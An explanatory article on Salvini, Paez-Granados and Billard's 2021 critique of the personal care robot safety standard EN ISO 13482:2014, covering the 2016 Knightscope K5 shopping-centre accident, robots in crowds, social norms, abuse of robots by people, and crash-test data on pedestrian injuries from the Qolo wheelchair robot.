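# Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard on the safety of mobile robots in public spaces

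## 2014 to 2016: a safety standard for care robots and an accident in a shopping centre

In 2021 Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, of the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (EPFL), published *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces*, a critique of EN ISO 13482:2014, the international safety standard for personal care robots. They argued that the standard cannot guarantee people's safety when these robots work in public, because it lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders. They asked for an amended standard or a new one.

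### What a robot safety standard does

A safety standard sets out the hazards that manufacturers of one kind of machine have to look for and the ways to deal with them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is a federation of national standards bodies. Its committee on automation systems prepared the standard for care robots together with a committee of CEN, the European standards body. CEN approved the text on 4 January 2014 and ISO published it the following month. The "EN" in the title marks the European adoption, which reproduces the ISO text unchanged. CEN's members had until August 2014 to make it a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflicted with it.

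*Robots at your service*, a consumer guide from the British standards body BSI, describes the standard as voluntary but explains how it can still affect manufacturers. If a company falsely claims compliance, customers can report it to Trading Standards, the British consumer protection service. After a serious incident, a court could use the standard as a benchmark of best practice, even against a company that never claimed to follow it.

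European law gives manufacturers a stronger reason to comply. The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) sets general safety requirements, and the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association gave CEN a mandate to write a standard that would offer one way to meet them. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites such a standard and at least one member state has adopted it, a manufacturer that complies with its binding clauses gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities initially assume the machine meets the corresponding legal requirements. The presumption applies only within the scope of the standard. The standard's contents still matter a good deal, even though it is voluntary, because most manufacturers would rather follow a recognised text than work out their own case for compliance.

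### What EN ISO 13482:2014 covers

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014) defines a service robot as one that performs useful tasks for people or equipment outside industrial automation. A personal care robot is a service robot whose actions contribute directly to improving people's quality of life, other than by medical means. The standard applies only to ground robots that travel at 20 km/h or less. It excludes toys, industrial robots, medical devices and robots for "military or public force" use.

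It deals in particular with three types:

- A mobile servant robot travels about and performs serving tasks in interaction with people, such as handling objects or exchanging information.
- A physical assistant robot supplements or augments a person's own abilities. Some fasten to the body, as an exoskeleton does, and others, such as powered walking aids, leave the user free to let go.
- A person carrier robot transports people to a destination.

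ISO's *Robotics* (2019), a technical report with guidelines on applying the standard, compares the mobile servant to a butler, waiter or receptionist. It explains that ISO picked these three types because they were the most commercialised, and it allows manufacturers to apply the standard to any other personal care robot.

A manufacturer begins with a risk assessment and then reduces the risks in a set order. The first step is inherently safe design, which removes hazards from the machine itself, for instance by rounding off an edge or making the robot lighter. Protective measures, such as a sensor that stops the motors, address the risks that remain after design. The manufacturer must then show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and addresses it with information for use (markings, warnings and a manual). This information does little for passers-by, who may notice a warning label but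 will never see the manual.

The protective measures use zones around the robot. Its sensors watch a monitored space. If a person enters the safeguarded space, the robot must respond, perhaps by slowing down, changing course or limiting its force. If the person enters the protective stop space, the robot must come to an orderly stop. The zones may be fixed or may change with the robot's shape and task. The 2019 guidelines add that a robot can also reach a safe state without stopping, by adjusting its speed to an obstacle's distance and relative speed.

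The standard then covers fifteen groups of hazards, from battery charging to navigation errors. It devotes about eight pages to robot motion and less than one to "lack of awareness of robots by humans", the hazard that someone has not noticed the robot. Manufacturers have to assess the risk of collisions, but ISO warned in the scope that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed for impacts. The EPFL group later did experimental work on this gap. The introduction said that future editions might give fuller figures for children, elderly people and pregnant women.

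### Operators, users and bystanders

The standard defines an operator as the person designated to change the robot's parameters and programs and to start, monitor and stop it. A user is either the operator or the beneficiary of the robot's service. Users include someone riding in a person carrier and someone to whom a mobile servant brings a drink.

The standard's list of terms has no entry for a bystander. The companion EPFL article *Safety Concerns Emerging from Robots Navigating in Crowded Pedestrian Areas* (Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard, 2021) describes bystanders as people who share a robot's operating environment without controlling or using the robot, and who may know nothing about how it works. One example is a person walking through a train station while a cleaning robot does its rounds. This person is not using the robot but may benefit indirectly from the clean floor, which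 slightly blurs the distinction between a bystander and the standard's "beneficiary".

The standard does take some account of these people. Its zones protect any "safety-related object", which includes all human beings, domestic animals and property. The risk assessment must consider the knowledge and physical condition of "users and other exposed persons". It must also consider unexpected human movement, for which the standard gives the example of somebody jumping in front of the robot from the side. So a manufacturer who reads the clause on risk assessment carefully will think about a child who darts across the robot's path. The 2021 critique is mainly about how much detailed guidance the standard then gives that manufacturer.

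### The accident at the Stanford Shopping Center

On 7 July 2016, a 16-month-old boy who was with his parents at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California, ran towards a robot. The robot was a K5, a patrol machine about five feet tall and weighing 300 pounds (136 kg), made by the Californian company Knightscope. The shopping centre had been using K5s since 2015 to alert the authorities to unusual noises, sudden changes in the surroundings and known criminals.

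His mother, Tiffany Teng, told the television station ABC7 that the robot hit her son's head, that he fell face down, and that "the robot did not stop and it kept moving forward". Farber (2016), in *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*, repeated her account that the machine then ran over his right foot. She told another local station, KTVU, that she saw her son bump into the robot and then saw it run over his foot, and that she stepped in front of the machine and tried to push it back (*Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*).

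*K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall* (Crowe, 2016) reprinted Knightscope's incident report. According to the report, the boy left his guardians at about 2:39 pm and began running towards the robot. It veered left to avoid him, but he ran backwards into its front quarter, "at which point the machine stopped" and he fell. The robot's sensors registered no vibration alert, and its motors did not fault, as they would have on meeting an obstacle. The robot resumed its patrol once the guardians had picked up the boy and the path was clear.

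In the company's account, as KTVU reported it from a description of the robot's camera footage, the robot veered away and stopped before the boy looked back at his parents, ran into it and fell. The robot was therefore standing still when they touched, whereas in the other version it was still moving. Teng denied the company's account and said that the cameras may not have captured everything.

The two sides are closer on the first contact than the headlines suggested, since Teng told KTVU that her son bumped into the robot. They disagree about whether it then rolled over his foot. Apart from the footage, Knightscope's main evidence that it didn't was that neither the vibration sensor nor the motors raised an alert. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the vibration sensor also raised no alert when the boy hit the robot hard enough to fall down, which everyone agrees happened. A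 wheel crossing a foot might well have caused a bigger jolt, but nobody outside the company could say how big a jolt would trigger the sensor.

The injuries were minor. Knightscope acknowledged a scrape on the leg and a bruise with minor swelling, and the parents described a swollen right foot, which was not broken. The swollen foot fits the parents' account better, though a fall could also have caused the swelling.

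The parents also said a security guard had told them that a robot had hurt another child days earlier. IBTimes UK's *Security robot floors toddler at US shopping mall* and reports in several other outlets repeated this claim, always attributing it to the parents. Knightscope called the July accident its first reported injury and cited 25,000 miles and 35,000 hours of operation without a reported incident. Both accounts could be true, because the company's figures covered only reported incidents.

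Within a week the shopping centre had taken its robots off patrol. Knightscope formally apologised to the family for what it called a "freakish accident" and invited them to its headquarters to meet the team.

No independent investigation of the accident appears to have been made public. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, lists 27 reports on the case under *Incident 51*. They consist of Knightscope's statement and many news stories and blog posts, one of which quotes a promise to investigate. Even so, the database classes the accident as a failure of "robustness", meaning that the system operated unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs. That label fits the parents' account better than the company's.

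This was normal for such robots. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, found no framework for investigating accidents with robots that work among the public, and wrote that they knew of the shopping-centre case only because the national press had reported it. Air accident investigators work from flight recorders and interviews, and keep their findings separate from questions of blame. In Palo Alto, by contrast, the company that built the robot held its sensor logs and issued the only technical account.

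### Whether the standard applied to the K5

European machinery law did not apply in California, and Knightscope named no safety standard in its statement. Whether a security robot falls under EN ISO 13482:2014 still matters, because it affects what one can fairly expect of the standard.

The K5 was clearly a service robot. Of the three types of personal care robot, it could only be a mobile servant, because it carried no passengers and gave nobody physical assistance. But it fits that type poorly, since a mobile servant performs its tasks "in interaction with humans" and the K5's task was to watch people and report to someone else. The ISO guidelines describe personal care robots as contributing to their users' quality of life through direct interaction. A shopper whom the robot films in passing is hardly interacting with it in that sense, even if "exchanging information" could be stretched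 to cover the K5's task.

It is also unclear whether the exclusion of "public force" robots applies to the K5. The German version of the scope refers to exercising public authority, which suggests the police and would leave a private guard robot inside the standard. The French version refers to maintaining public order, which is closer to what a mall guard does. Salvini and colleagues counted "security patrollers" among the personal care robots that the standard covers. The guidelines leave much of the decision to the manufacturer, who chooses the robot's type and intended use when more than one could apply. On balance, the K5 fitted none of the three types well, and a manufacturer could have argued that the standard applied or that it did not.

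### What each account asks of a standard

If the parents were right, the K5 failed to detect a small child in its path, or detected him too late, and kept moving after touching him. EN ISO 13482:2014 already addresses both failures in its clauses on environmental sensing, stopping and force control. A standard might need to be more specific, for example by requiring tests with a toddler-height obstacle, or requiring a robot to stay still after any contact until a person has checked what it hit. But a robot that behaved as the parents described would have failed to meet the existing standard, if it had applied.

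Knightscope's account is harder for a standard to deal with. In it, the sensors worked, the robot steered away and stopped, and a child still ended up on the floor with a scraped leg. More sensing would not have helped much. The robot would have had to be safe to run into, which depends on its shape, its surface and how firmly it stands when hit. ISO's definition of relative speed covers this case because it uses the difference between the velocities of the robot and the person. If a child runs into a stationary robot, the relative speed is the child's running speed, and a limit on the robot's speed does not reduce it. In 2014 the standard also had no recognised injury limits that would tell a designer how hard a 16-month-old could safely hit the casing.

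## 2018 to 2021: the paper's argument that the standard leaves bystanders out

The 2021 critique came out of CrowdBot, an EU-funded research project that began in 2018 and aimed to move robots safely through dense crowds. Most mobile robots stop when a person or an obstacle comes too close. *Helping robots assist people in crowded environments*, the project's entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research results, explains that this rule keeps robots out of busy places. INRIA, the French national institute for computer science, led a consortium of seven research organisations. They worked with a semi-autonomous wheelchair, the humanoid robot Pepper, and cuyBot, a machine still under development that people in a packed crowd would touch and push.

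The consortium did not want to rely on slow, soft-shelled robots, which are fairly safe but tend to halt whenever they sense contact. According to CORDIS, any robot, heavy or light, had to navigate safely at the pace of the crowd, using its own sensors and no pre-loaded map. The consortium also promised safety, ethical and legal recommendations, which it hoped would eventually lead to a way of certifying robots for use among crowds.

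Salvini, Paez-Granados and Billard did their part of this work at EPFL's Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory, which Billard heads. The laboratory's test machine was Qolo, a standing wheelchair from the University of Tsukuba in Japan. EPFL's *Control for wheelchair robots to mitigate risk of collision in crowds* reports that the researchers found no legislation on the safety of the robot's users and the people near them, so they began working through the risks themselves. In 2018, Salvini co-wrote a workshop paper, "From freezing to jostling robots", which CORDIS's *Safe Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* lists among the project's publications. The three submitted their critique of the standard in November 2019. The journal accepted it a year later and published it in July 2021.

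This background probably explains why crowds come first in the paper's list of problems. Engineers building a robot to brush against pedestrians soon need to know how hard that contact may be, and in 2019 no standard specified a limit.

### The steps of the argument

In the abstract, Salvini and colleagues note that robots of the kinds covered by the standard already carry people and objects, give information and patrol in public spaces. They argue the standard tacitly assumes that private spaces, such as households and offices, present the same hazards as public ones. They say public spaces differ in at least three ways that affect safety: they contain crowds, people in them follow social norms about distance and passing, and some people misbehave towards robots. A robot could therefore meet the standard's requirements and still be unsafe in a railway station.

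The argument depends mostly on the claim about private spaces. A household knows who will meet its robot and can teach them what it does, and an employer can train office staff. Nobody can do this for the people who pass through a station in a day. Karakaya (2025) draws a similar contrast with factories, where the people around a robot are typically experts such as engineers, while those around a robot in public include children, elderly people and others who know nothing about robotics.

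Private and public spaces differ in degree. Children may well kick the robot at home, and a school corridor can be as crowded as a station even though strangers cannot walk in. A difference of degree is enough for the argument if crowding, broken norms and abuse are common enough in public to need requirements of their own.

### Crowds and the freezing robot problem

A robot plans its route by predicting where the people around it will be over the next few seconds. The further ahead it predicts, the less certain the prediction becomes, and the larger the area that each person might occupy. There is still room between these areas in a quiet hall, but in a dense crowd they merge, every route seems to carry an unacceptable risk of collision, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive movements. Trautman and Krause called this the "freezing robot problem" in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010).

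Trautman and Krause argued that better prediction, the obvious remedy, would not be enough. Even a robot that knew exactly where each person would walk might find no gap in a dense enough crowd. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a planner that treats pedestrians as obstacles with fixed paths does not account for this. Their method predicted the movements of the robot and the pedestrians jointly, so the robot could plan for some cooperation.

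A simple stopping rule can bring a robot to a standstill without any of this planning. If a robot with a radius of half a metre has to stop whenever somebody stands within a metre of its front half, it needs a clear zone of about 3.1 square metres. If people were scattered at random, the zone would be empty about 73% of the time with one person per ten square metres, and about 4% of the time with one person per square metre. Real pedestrians are not scattered at random, and the standard allows the size of the zone to change with the robot's task, but a robot with a rule like this would make little progress at rush hour.

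In the companion article, Salvini and colleagues use imagined scenarios in an airport to explain why standing still may not be safe. In one, a traveller with reduced mobility drives a semi-autonomous wheelchair towards a closing gate while a Pepper robot follows with the luggage. The two machines lose contact if they are more than two metres apart. A disorganised group of teenagers comes the other way, and a few of them approach Pepper because it looks cute and they want to touch it. Pepper stops to avoid hurting them and loses track of the wheelchair, and the traveller misses the plane.

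The result there is a missed flight. In another scenario, the wheelchair is moving with a dense crowd when somebody gets in front of it. If it stops suddenly to avoid touching that person, the people walking behind, who had no reason to expect the stop, may collide with it. A powered wheelchair can weigh up to 250 kg, and the article mentions that such a collision could be especially harmful to pregnant women. If the robot then stays where it is, it also becomes an obstacle that the crowd has to squeeze around.

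No accident record supports this scenario, and people stop abruptly in crowds every day, usually without hurting anyone. A heavy robot differs from a person, though, because it barely gives way when somebody walks into it. Only data could show how often a sudden stop would injure the people behind the robot, compared with how often it would spare the person in front.

As an alternative, Salvini and colleagues discuss accepting some contact and making it gentle. They suggest that at a given density of pedestrians, it might be less dangerous for a robot to bump softly into the person ahead and push them along than to stop and risk a larger pile-up. The EPFL team modified Qolo to work this way. They added front bumpers that measure the force of a contact, and the controller keeps that force low while the robot continues moving around the obstacle.

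The argument about crowds bears most directly on the standard here, because an orderly stop is one of the standard's basic protective measures. ISO's 2019 guidelines allow manufacturers to design a robot that reaches a safe state without stopping, but they don't give the crowd density, speed and force at which a nudge becomes safer than a stop.

### Social norms and proxemics

Pedestrians avoid each other largely by convention. They keep to one side of a corridor, leave some space around strangers, give way at narrow points, and read each other's gaze and gestures. Researchers call the study of personal spacing proxemics. These conventions let people guess early what someone coming towards them will do, so both can adjust course slightly.

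Pedestrians can't reliably guess where a robot will go if it passes on the unexpected side or cuts between two people walking together. A pedestrian may then step into its path, or dodge it and knock someone else over. In the second case, the robot's collision sensors would register nothing because it touched nobody.

One of the airport scenarios shows the opposite case. A passenger with a lot of baggage has to cross a busy junction where many Pepper robots are driving back to their charging stations. The robots follow social rules of navigation, and their interface shows her that they have detected her, how long they will wait and which way they will go next, so she crosses without losing time.

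Copying human manners can also go wrong. In another scenario, Pepper gently touches the shoulder of someone blocking its way and asks to pass. The person turns abruptly and knocks the robot off balance. Pepper throws its arms forward to steady itself and hits a passer-by. Its arm gives way on contact, but the recoil still sends it spinning towards the wheelchair, which jerks out of the way and rolls over an elderly person's foot. The chain of events is rather elaborate, but each machine follows a sensible rule, and the person who gets hurt had nothing to do with either.

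Some experimental evidence suggests that rules between people do not carry over unchanged to robots. The companion article cites Hanajima and colleagues, who varied the speed and distance of a mobile robot as it approached people, and recorded the electrical activity of their skin and their own ratings. A robot that moved close by made them more anxious than one that kept its distance, whatever its speed. The article also cites Pham and colleagues, who studied a personal mobility vehicle among pedestrians and found that fear and discomfort increased as the crowd became denser.

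These studies measured discomfort, not injury. Salvini and colleagues treat discomfort as a hazard in its own right, and they also count failure to follow social rules as a physical hazard. The physical hazard seems plausible, but neither experiment tested it. A requirement to follow social rules would also be hard to write, because conventions differ between cultures and no robot can keep a fixed distance from people who are packed together. A standard could more easily require a manufacturer to test whether pedestrians who have never seen the robot can tell where it is about to go.

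### Misbehaviour

The paper calls people's misuse and abuse of robots "misbehaviours". It cites *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots* (2015), a study by Brščić and colleagues in a Japanese shopping mall. Children persistently blocked the robot's way, and some insulted, kicked or punched it. The researchers used their observations to build a statistical model of when abuse was likely, and combined it with a simulation of how pedestrians move. The robot could then predict a risky situation and leave before the abuse began. In a trial in the mall, this reduced abuse.

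In these cases people mistreated the robot, but doing so can also endanger bystanders. A shoved robot can run into another person or fall on them. A robot surrounded by children is stuck, as it would be in a crowd, and if it escapes, it changes course for a reason that other shoppers cannot see. The children need not mean any harm. A drawing in the companion article shows a group poking at a humanoid robot because they like the look of it, until it loses its balance.

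Adults do such things too. The reference list also covers the attacks on self-driving cars in Arizona. By the end of 2018, people in Chandler had thrown stones at Waymo's test vans and slashed a tyre, and one man had pointed a gun at a van's safety driver. The attacks show that some strangers will attack an autonomous vehicle on sight, which a manufacturer that had tested its robot only among colleagues might not expect. They are little evidence of how often people would attack a slow machine in a shopping centre, and the care robot standard does not cover cars. Hacking is another form of misbehaviour. Anyone who took over a robot's controls could drive it into people or switch off its sensors.

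The paper cites no report of the Stanford accident, which does not fit the three properties well. None of the accounts described a dense crowd, and a 16-month-old who runs towards a robot is not misbehaving. The closest match is social norms, because a toddler has not yet learned them and will not step aside for a heavy machine. Salvini and colleagues wrote of "at least" three properties, so the list could also include the presence of people who cannot be expected to follow any rules around a robot.

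### Whether general risk assessment already covers bystanders

A defender of the standard could answer that manufacturers already have to consider all of this. BSI's summary of the scope covers use for the intended purpose "or under conditions which can reasonably be foreseen", and anyone who sells a robot to a railway station can foresee rush-hour crowds. The risk assessment has to consider every exposed person, and under the Machinery Directive manufacturers are expected to allow for misuse that results from readily predictable human behaviour. It has surely been predictable since at least 2015 that children will block a robot's path. Winfield and colleagues note that the hazards in the standard also include wrong decisions by the robot, and that category is broad enough to include a badly chosen stop.

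Some publications treated the standard as covering public spaces. In its consumer guide, BSI lists carrying people "around public buildings or other public spaces" among the things personal care robots can do. *What happens when your robots go haywire*, a Raconteur article for business readers, describes the standard as including guidance for mobile robots in public spaces. In its 2019 guidelines, ISO goes further and considers how to apply the standard to all service robots.

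This objection succeeds against the strongest wording of the critique. The abstract goes too far in claiming that the standard "lacks requirements to protect pedestrians and bystanders", because the standard's protective zones apply to everyone who enters them. But the evidence that the standard was meant for public spaces does little to weaken the critique. Salvini and colleagues complained that the standard treats public and private spaces alike, and it does cover both with one set of requirements.

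Their best reply is that, in practice, a general duty to consider everyone exposed leaves the manufacturer to decide which situations to examine, how to test them and how much remaining risk to accept. One company might test its robot among fifty volunteers who push and dawdle, and another might write a paragraph concluding that the robot will stop. Both could say they had assessed the risk of crowds. Because European authorities initially presume that a machine built to the standard is lawful, the second company might not have to defend its paragraph until somebody got hurt.

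Instructions in a manual also do little for bystanders. The companion article illustrates this with runfun, a robot that leads its user on outdoor runs. The robot catches and breaks a passer-by's handbag. The bag's owner asks the runner to pay, the runner turns to the manufacturer, and the manufacturer replies that the manual clearly told users to slow down near pedestrians.

Manufacturers also lack data to base their own judgement on. A BSI spokesperson quoted by Raconteur points out that the available safety data came from experiments on fit, healthy volunteers of working age, and asks whether it is valid for robots in public places. Even a conscientious manufacturer that foresees its robot hitting an elderly person's shin may not know how much force the shin can bear. Paez Granados, Gonon and Salvini (2020) similarly complained in *Physical Safety in Collisions Between Robots and Pedestrians*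 that safety requirements concentrate on end-users and often leave out pedestrians.

A harder objection, which better wording would not remove, is that standards bodies normally write down what an industry has already learned to do. In 2021 engineers had not agreed on how a robot should behave in a dense crowd, which is why CrowdBot existed. A detailed requirement written too early could have locked in a poor method, perhaps by requiring stops that later turned out to hurt people. This objection supports starting with test methods and injury data and leaving specific behaviours for later. It is a weaker reason to leave the standard unchanged, because people were already sharing spaces with these robots.

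Developers have used the standard in public settings while recognising its limits. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports that the panel for a trial in a public library adopted ISO 13482 as one of two core safety standards, although it also notes that few standards, if any, apply to robots in public spaces.

### An amended standard or a new one

Salvini and colleagues proposed either filling the gaps in EN ISO 13482:2014 or writing a separate standard for robots in public spaces. In the abstract, they did not choose between the two, and said the article aimed to make stakeholders more aware of the problem.

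Amending the standard would be faster than writing a new one. Manufacturers already know the text, its risk assessment method would work just as well in a station, and ISO's 2014 edition has an annex linking it to the Machinery Directive's requirements. A revision could add bystanders to the list of terms, describe crowds and abuse as hazards, and set tests for them. A company whose robot works in both care homes and shopping centres would still have only one standard to follow.

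Security robots such as the K5, delivery robots and cleaning robots fit poorly in the category of personal care, so an amendment that kept the old scope would leave it unclear whether the standard covers them. Yet a pedestrian who collides with one of these robots needs the same protection whatever the robot is for. A new standard could define its scope by where robots operate and cover any robot that shares a space with the public. It would take longer to write, and some robots would then fall under two standards, whose requirements someone would have to reconcile.

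A new standard could also give duties to the people who manage public spaces. A robot's manufacturer cannot control how many people enter a station, but the station's management can keep robots off the concourse at rush hour or have staff accompany them. Such duties would not fit well in EN ISO 13482:2014, which mainly addresses manufacturers.

Some of the measures Salvini and colleagues discuss are beyond the scope of any technical standard and would be for governments and city councils to decide. In the companion article, they ask whether pavements should have separate lanes for fast-moving robots and slower pedestrians, with speed limits and fines. They also consider limiting the number of robots in public and giving some priority, since a disabled person's claim to move about in a robotic wheelchair may outweigh a customer's wish for a faster delivery. Billard later suggested, in EPFL's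 account of the project, that laws might keep delivery robots and similar vehicles out of very busy areas.

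## 2020 to 2022: measuring what a collision does to a pedestrian

A standard that requires robots to limit harm to bystanders needs a figure for how hard a robot may hit them, and the 2014 edition had none. Between 2020 and 2022, the EPFL group listed the ways a robot can hurt a pedestrian, simulated collisions, and then drove a robot into crash-test dummies.

### Kinds of contact

In the companion article, Salvini and colleagues distinguish six kinds of physical contact:

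- Collision: a moving robot and a person hit each other with force.
- Crush: the robot presses on a body part, for instance by rolling over a foot or pinning someone against a wall.
- Push: the robot forces someone out of position, and the person may fall or hit somebody else.
- Swipe: the robot and a person rub against each other sideways, which can cause cuts or burns if the robot has sharp edges or hot parts.
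- Drag: the robot pulls someone along, typically by clothing caught in a hook or gap.
- Touch: the two are simply in contact, as in a packed queue, where a moving part can still pinch.

One accident can combine several of these. In the parents' account of the Stanford accident, a collision came first and a crush followed.

Each kind of contact can be unintended or intended. A robot might deliberately touch the back of someone blocking its way. Shrestha and colleagues, whom the article cites, found that people standing still moved fairly consistently in the direction a robot arm pressed them, and that they reacted much better to the contact after a spoken warning. People also touch robots on purpose, to ask for a service or to damage them. The robot's controller has to distinguish these cases very quickly, because yielding is right when someone pushes gently but may be wrong after a collision.

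The article also lists sixteen psychological hazards. People may find a robot frightening, uncanny or hard to understand, feel watched by its cameras, or become emotionally attached to it. Salvini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has suitable tools for measuring how severe these harms are, so a standard could hardly set limits for them. Physical injury is easier to measure, although the available measures were developed for other machines.

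### How engineers rate an injury

Car-safety engineers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which has seven levels from no injury to death. Level 1 is minor, level 2 moderate and level 3 serious, and "AIS3+" means serious or worse. An injury criterion converts a dummy's sensor readings into the probability of an injury reaching one of these levels.

The head injury criterion (HIC) uses the acceleration of the head. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, used a version that looks for the worst stretch of the impact, up to 15 milliseconds long. The score is the highest value of:

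duration × (average acceleration)^2.5

Duration is in seconds and acceleration in multiples of gravity (g). Doubling the acceleration multiplies the score by almost six. An average head acceleration of 64 g over the full 15 milliseconds gives a score of about 490. European car testers associate a score of 500 with a 5% chance of serious injury in a child.

Chest compression is simpler. It measures how far the impact pushes in the ribcage, which indicates the risk of broken ribs.

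The two criteria can give different results for the same impact. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) explain in *Requirements for Safe Robots* that criteria based on acceleration fail when a robot slowly presses a trapped person against something. The head barely accelerates, so the HIC stays near zero however much force the robot exerts. Chest compression reflects this kind of harm. In their simulations of a trapped chest hit at 2 m/s, heavier robots caused more compression and a higher expected level of injury.

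### Why data from cars and robot arms do not transfer

Salvini and colleagues say mobile robots weigh 20 to 250 kg and move at up to about 2 m/s, a brisk walk. These robots mostly hit people's lower limbs. The existing data on robot collisions came largely from industrial arms, which tend to hit the upper body of an adult worker. Those tests mostly used masses of up to 24 kg, with some at 67 kg, and speeds of 2 to 18 m/s.

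Car data come from heavier machines moving at much higher speeds. Haddadin and colleagues note that car crash tests usually begin at about 10 m/s. Park, Haddadin and Albu-Schäffer (2011) argued that no service robot of the time reached the critical HIC values, so the criterion was of little use for assessing the lesser injuries that robots were likely to cause. They favoured using chest compression and the force needed to break a bone as measures. Seat belts and airbags also shield a car's occupants from its structure, whereas a pedestrian hits the robot's hard casing directly.

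### The conflict over heavy robots

In the companion article, Salvini and colleagues cite *On making robots understand safety* (2012), a study of robot arms, which found that injuries are unavoidable with robots above 16 kg. They conclude that such robots should slow almost to a standstill near people. Every mobile robot in the weight range they consider is heavier than this, so the rule would bring back the freezing robot problem for all of them.

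They also report collision studies using dummies that represented children aged six and ten. The robots weighed 80, 100 or 200 kg and travelled at 0.55 or 1.66 m/s. The probability of even minor or moderate injury was low, based on head, neck and chest criteria.

The results probably conflict partly because the studies define injury differently. The 2012 study dealt with soft tissue and considered the shape of the part that hits the person, so a cut from a sharp edge would count. Measuring head acceleration and chest compression does not reveal a cut or a broken shin. Both results can therefore be right, but neither gives a general speed limit for a 100 kg robot among pedestrians.

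Kinetic energy is half the mass times the speed squared, so tripling a robot's speed multiplies its energy by nine. A 100 kg robot carries about 15 joules at 0.55 m/s, roughly as much as a one-kilogram bag of sugar that has fallen 1.5 metres. At 1.66 m/s it carries about 138 joules, as much as the same bag after a fall of 14 metres.

Energy alone is still a poor guide to injury, because most of it may not go into deforming the person's body. Suppose the faster robot hits a 15 kg child who is free to move. If both behave as simple masses, at most about 18 of the 138 joules can go into deforming the child and the bumper, and the rest remains in the motion of the robot and child after the impact. If the child is standing against a wall, nearly all 138 joules can go into deformation unless the brakes absorb some. Injury also depends on which body part the robot hits, how hard and how wide the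 contact surface is, and how fragile the person is.

In a free collision, a robot's mass affects the peak force less than it affects the energy. In Haddadin and colleagues' model of a blow to the head, peak force is proportional to speed but depends on the robot's mass only through the factor √(M/(M+m)), where M is the robot's mass and m the head's. With a 4 kg head, a 17 kg robot produces 90% of the maximum possible force for its speed. Going from 100 to 200 kg at the same speed doubles the energy but raises the peak force by only about 1%.

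A toddler is smaller than either dummy in the earlier studies. A bumper that would hit a ten-year-old's legs may hit a toddler's chest or head, and a lighter head accelerates more under the same force.

### Simulated collisions with Qolo

In 2020 Paez Granados and colleagues simulated Qolo, the group's standing wheelchair, colliding with a walking man 1.75 metres tall and a walking child 1 metre tall. The pedestrians' movements came from motion-capture recordings. The simulation assumed the worst case, in which neither the robot nor the pedestrian tried to avoid the impact.

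The method had three phases. The first found which parts of the robot and the body would collide. The second estimated the peak force at each point and divided it by the force at which that body part begins to hurt. A result above one counted as unsafe. The third used the results to recommend changes to the robot's shape, covering, sensors and control.

As an example of the third phase, the researchers compared three reactions after contact: no reaction, an emergency stop with the brakes on, and a controlled response that tried to reduce the contact force to zero. Emergency braking made injury less likely than the controlled response did, which is awkward for the group's idea of a robot that yields and keeps moving with the crowd. Paez Granados and colleagues answered that a robot that halts completely may cause abrupt reactions in the people around it. But each simulated collision involved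 only one pedestrian, so the simulation could not show whether stopping would harm the people behind more than it helped the person in front.

The pain limits were another weakness. They apply only to healthy adults and came from ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside trained operators. The researchers wrote that the limits were not valid for the child model and gave no real guarantee of safety. Pain also differs from injury, since a force can hurt without doing damage.

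### The 2022 crash tests

Paez-Granados and Billard then replaced the simulated pedestrians with instrumented dummies at a car crash-test centre in Biel, Switzerland. A rail system drove Qolo into them at 1.0, 1.5 or about 3.1 m/s. The robot weighed 60 kg empty, about as much as some delivery or cleaning robots, and 133 kg with a dummy passenger. The 15 kg child dummy represented a three-year-old, and the adult dummy an average-sized man. A flat nylon plate on the robot struck the child dummy's head, chest or legs and the adult dummy's lower legs.

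The top speed is higher than the 2 m/s of a typical mobile robot because it is a relative speed. For example, it represents a robot moving at 1.5 m/s and a pedestrian walking towards it at 1.6 m/s.

The table gives the injury probabilities Paez-Granados and Billard calculated. The first three results columns are for the 133 kg robot, and the last covers falls caused by either version of the robot.

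| Impact speed | Child's head, serious injury | Child's chest, serious injury | Adult's lower leg, moderate injury or worse | Child's head hitting the ground, serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 8% | 38–62% |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.1% | 1.6% | 15% | 7–68% |
| 3.0–3.2 m/s | 14% | 40–51% | 22–33% | 0.3–99% |

The abstract of *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* also gives a 20% risk of serious neck injury to the child at 3.1 m/s. In direct impacts at 1.5 m/s and below, serious head and chest injuries were very unlikely, which fits reasonably well with the earlier results for older children. These injuries were no longer very unlikely at twice that speed.

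The abstract's figure of about 50% for the chest is uncertain. It comes from one impact at 3.1 m/s, and a repeat at 3.2 m/s gave 40%. It also depends on the choice of injury criterion. The first impact pushed the chest in by 27.6 mm, which is less than the 33 mm associated with a 20% risk of serious injury under limits developed for seat belts. Paez-Granados and Billard instead used a curve for blunt impacts from airbags, which gives 51% for the same measurement.

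A low HIC did not rule out a milder head injury either. The head impact at 1.5 m/s had an HIC of only 44, but its peak acceleration was almost exactly 62 g, the threshold the researchers used for concussion in young people.

The falls are the most troubling result. Every impact knocked the dummy over, and in 7 of the 14 child tests the chance of a serious head injury from hitting the concrete was above 50%. Two of those seven tests were at 1.0 m/s, where the robot's impact itself had done almost no harm. Faster impacts did not reliably cause worse falls. Of the three adult falls analysed, only the one after the 1.5 m/s impact was dangerous, and the one after the 3.1 m/s impact carried almost no risk. The severity of a fall depended largely on whether the shoulders or the head hit the ground first.

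A dummy cannot step back or put out its hands, so a healthy adult would fall less often than the dummies did in these tests. The difference may be smaller for a toddler or a frail elderly person. A speed limit chosen only to make the first blow harmless could still leave a serious risk from the fall.

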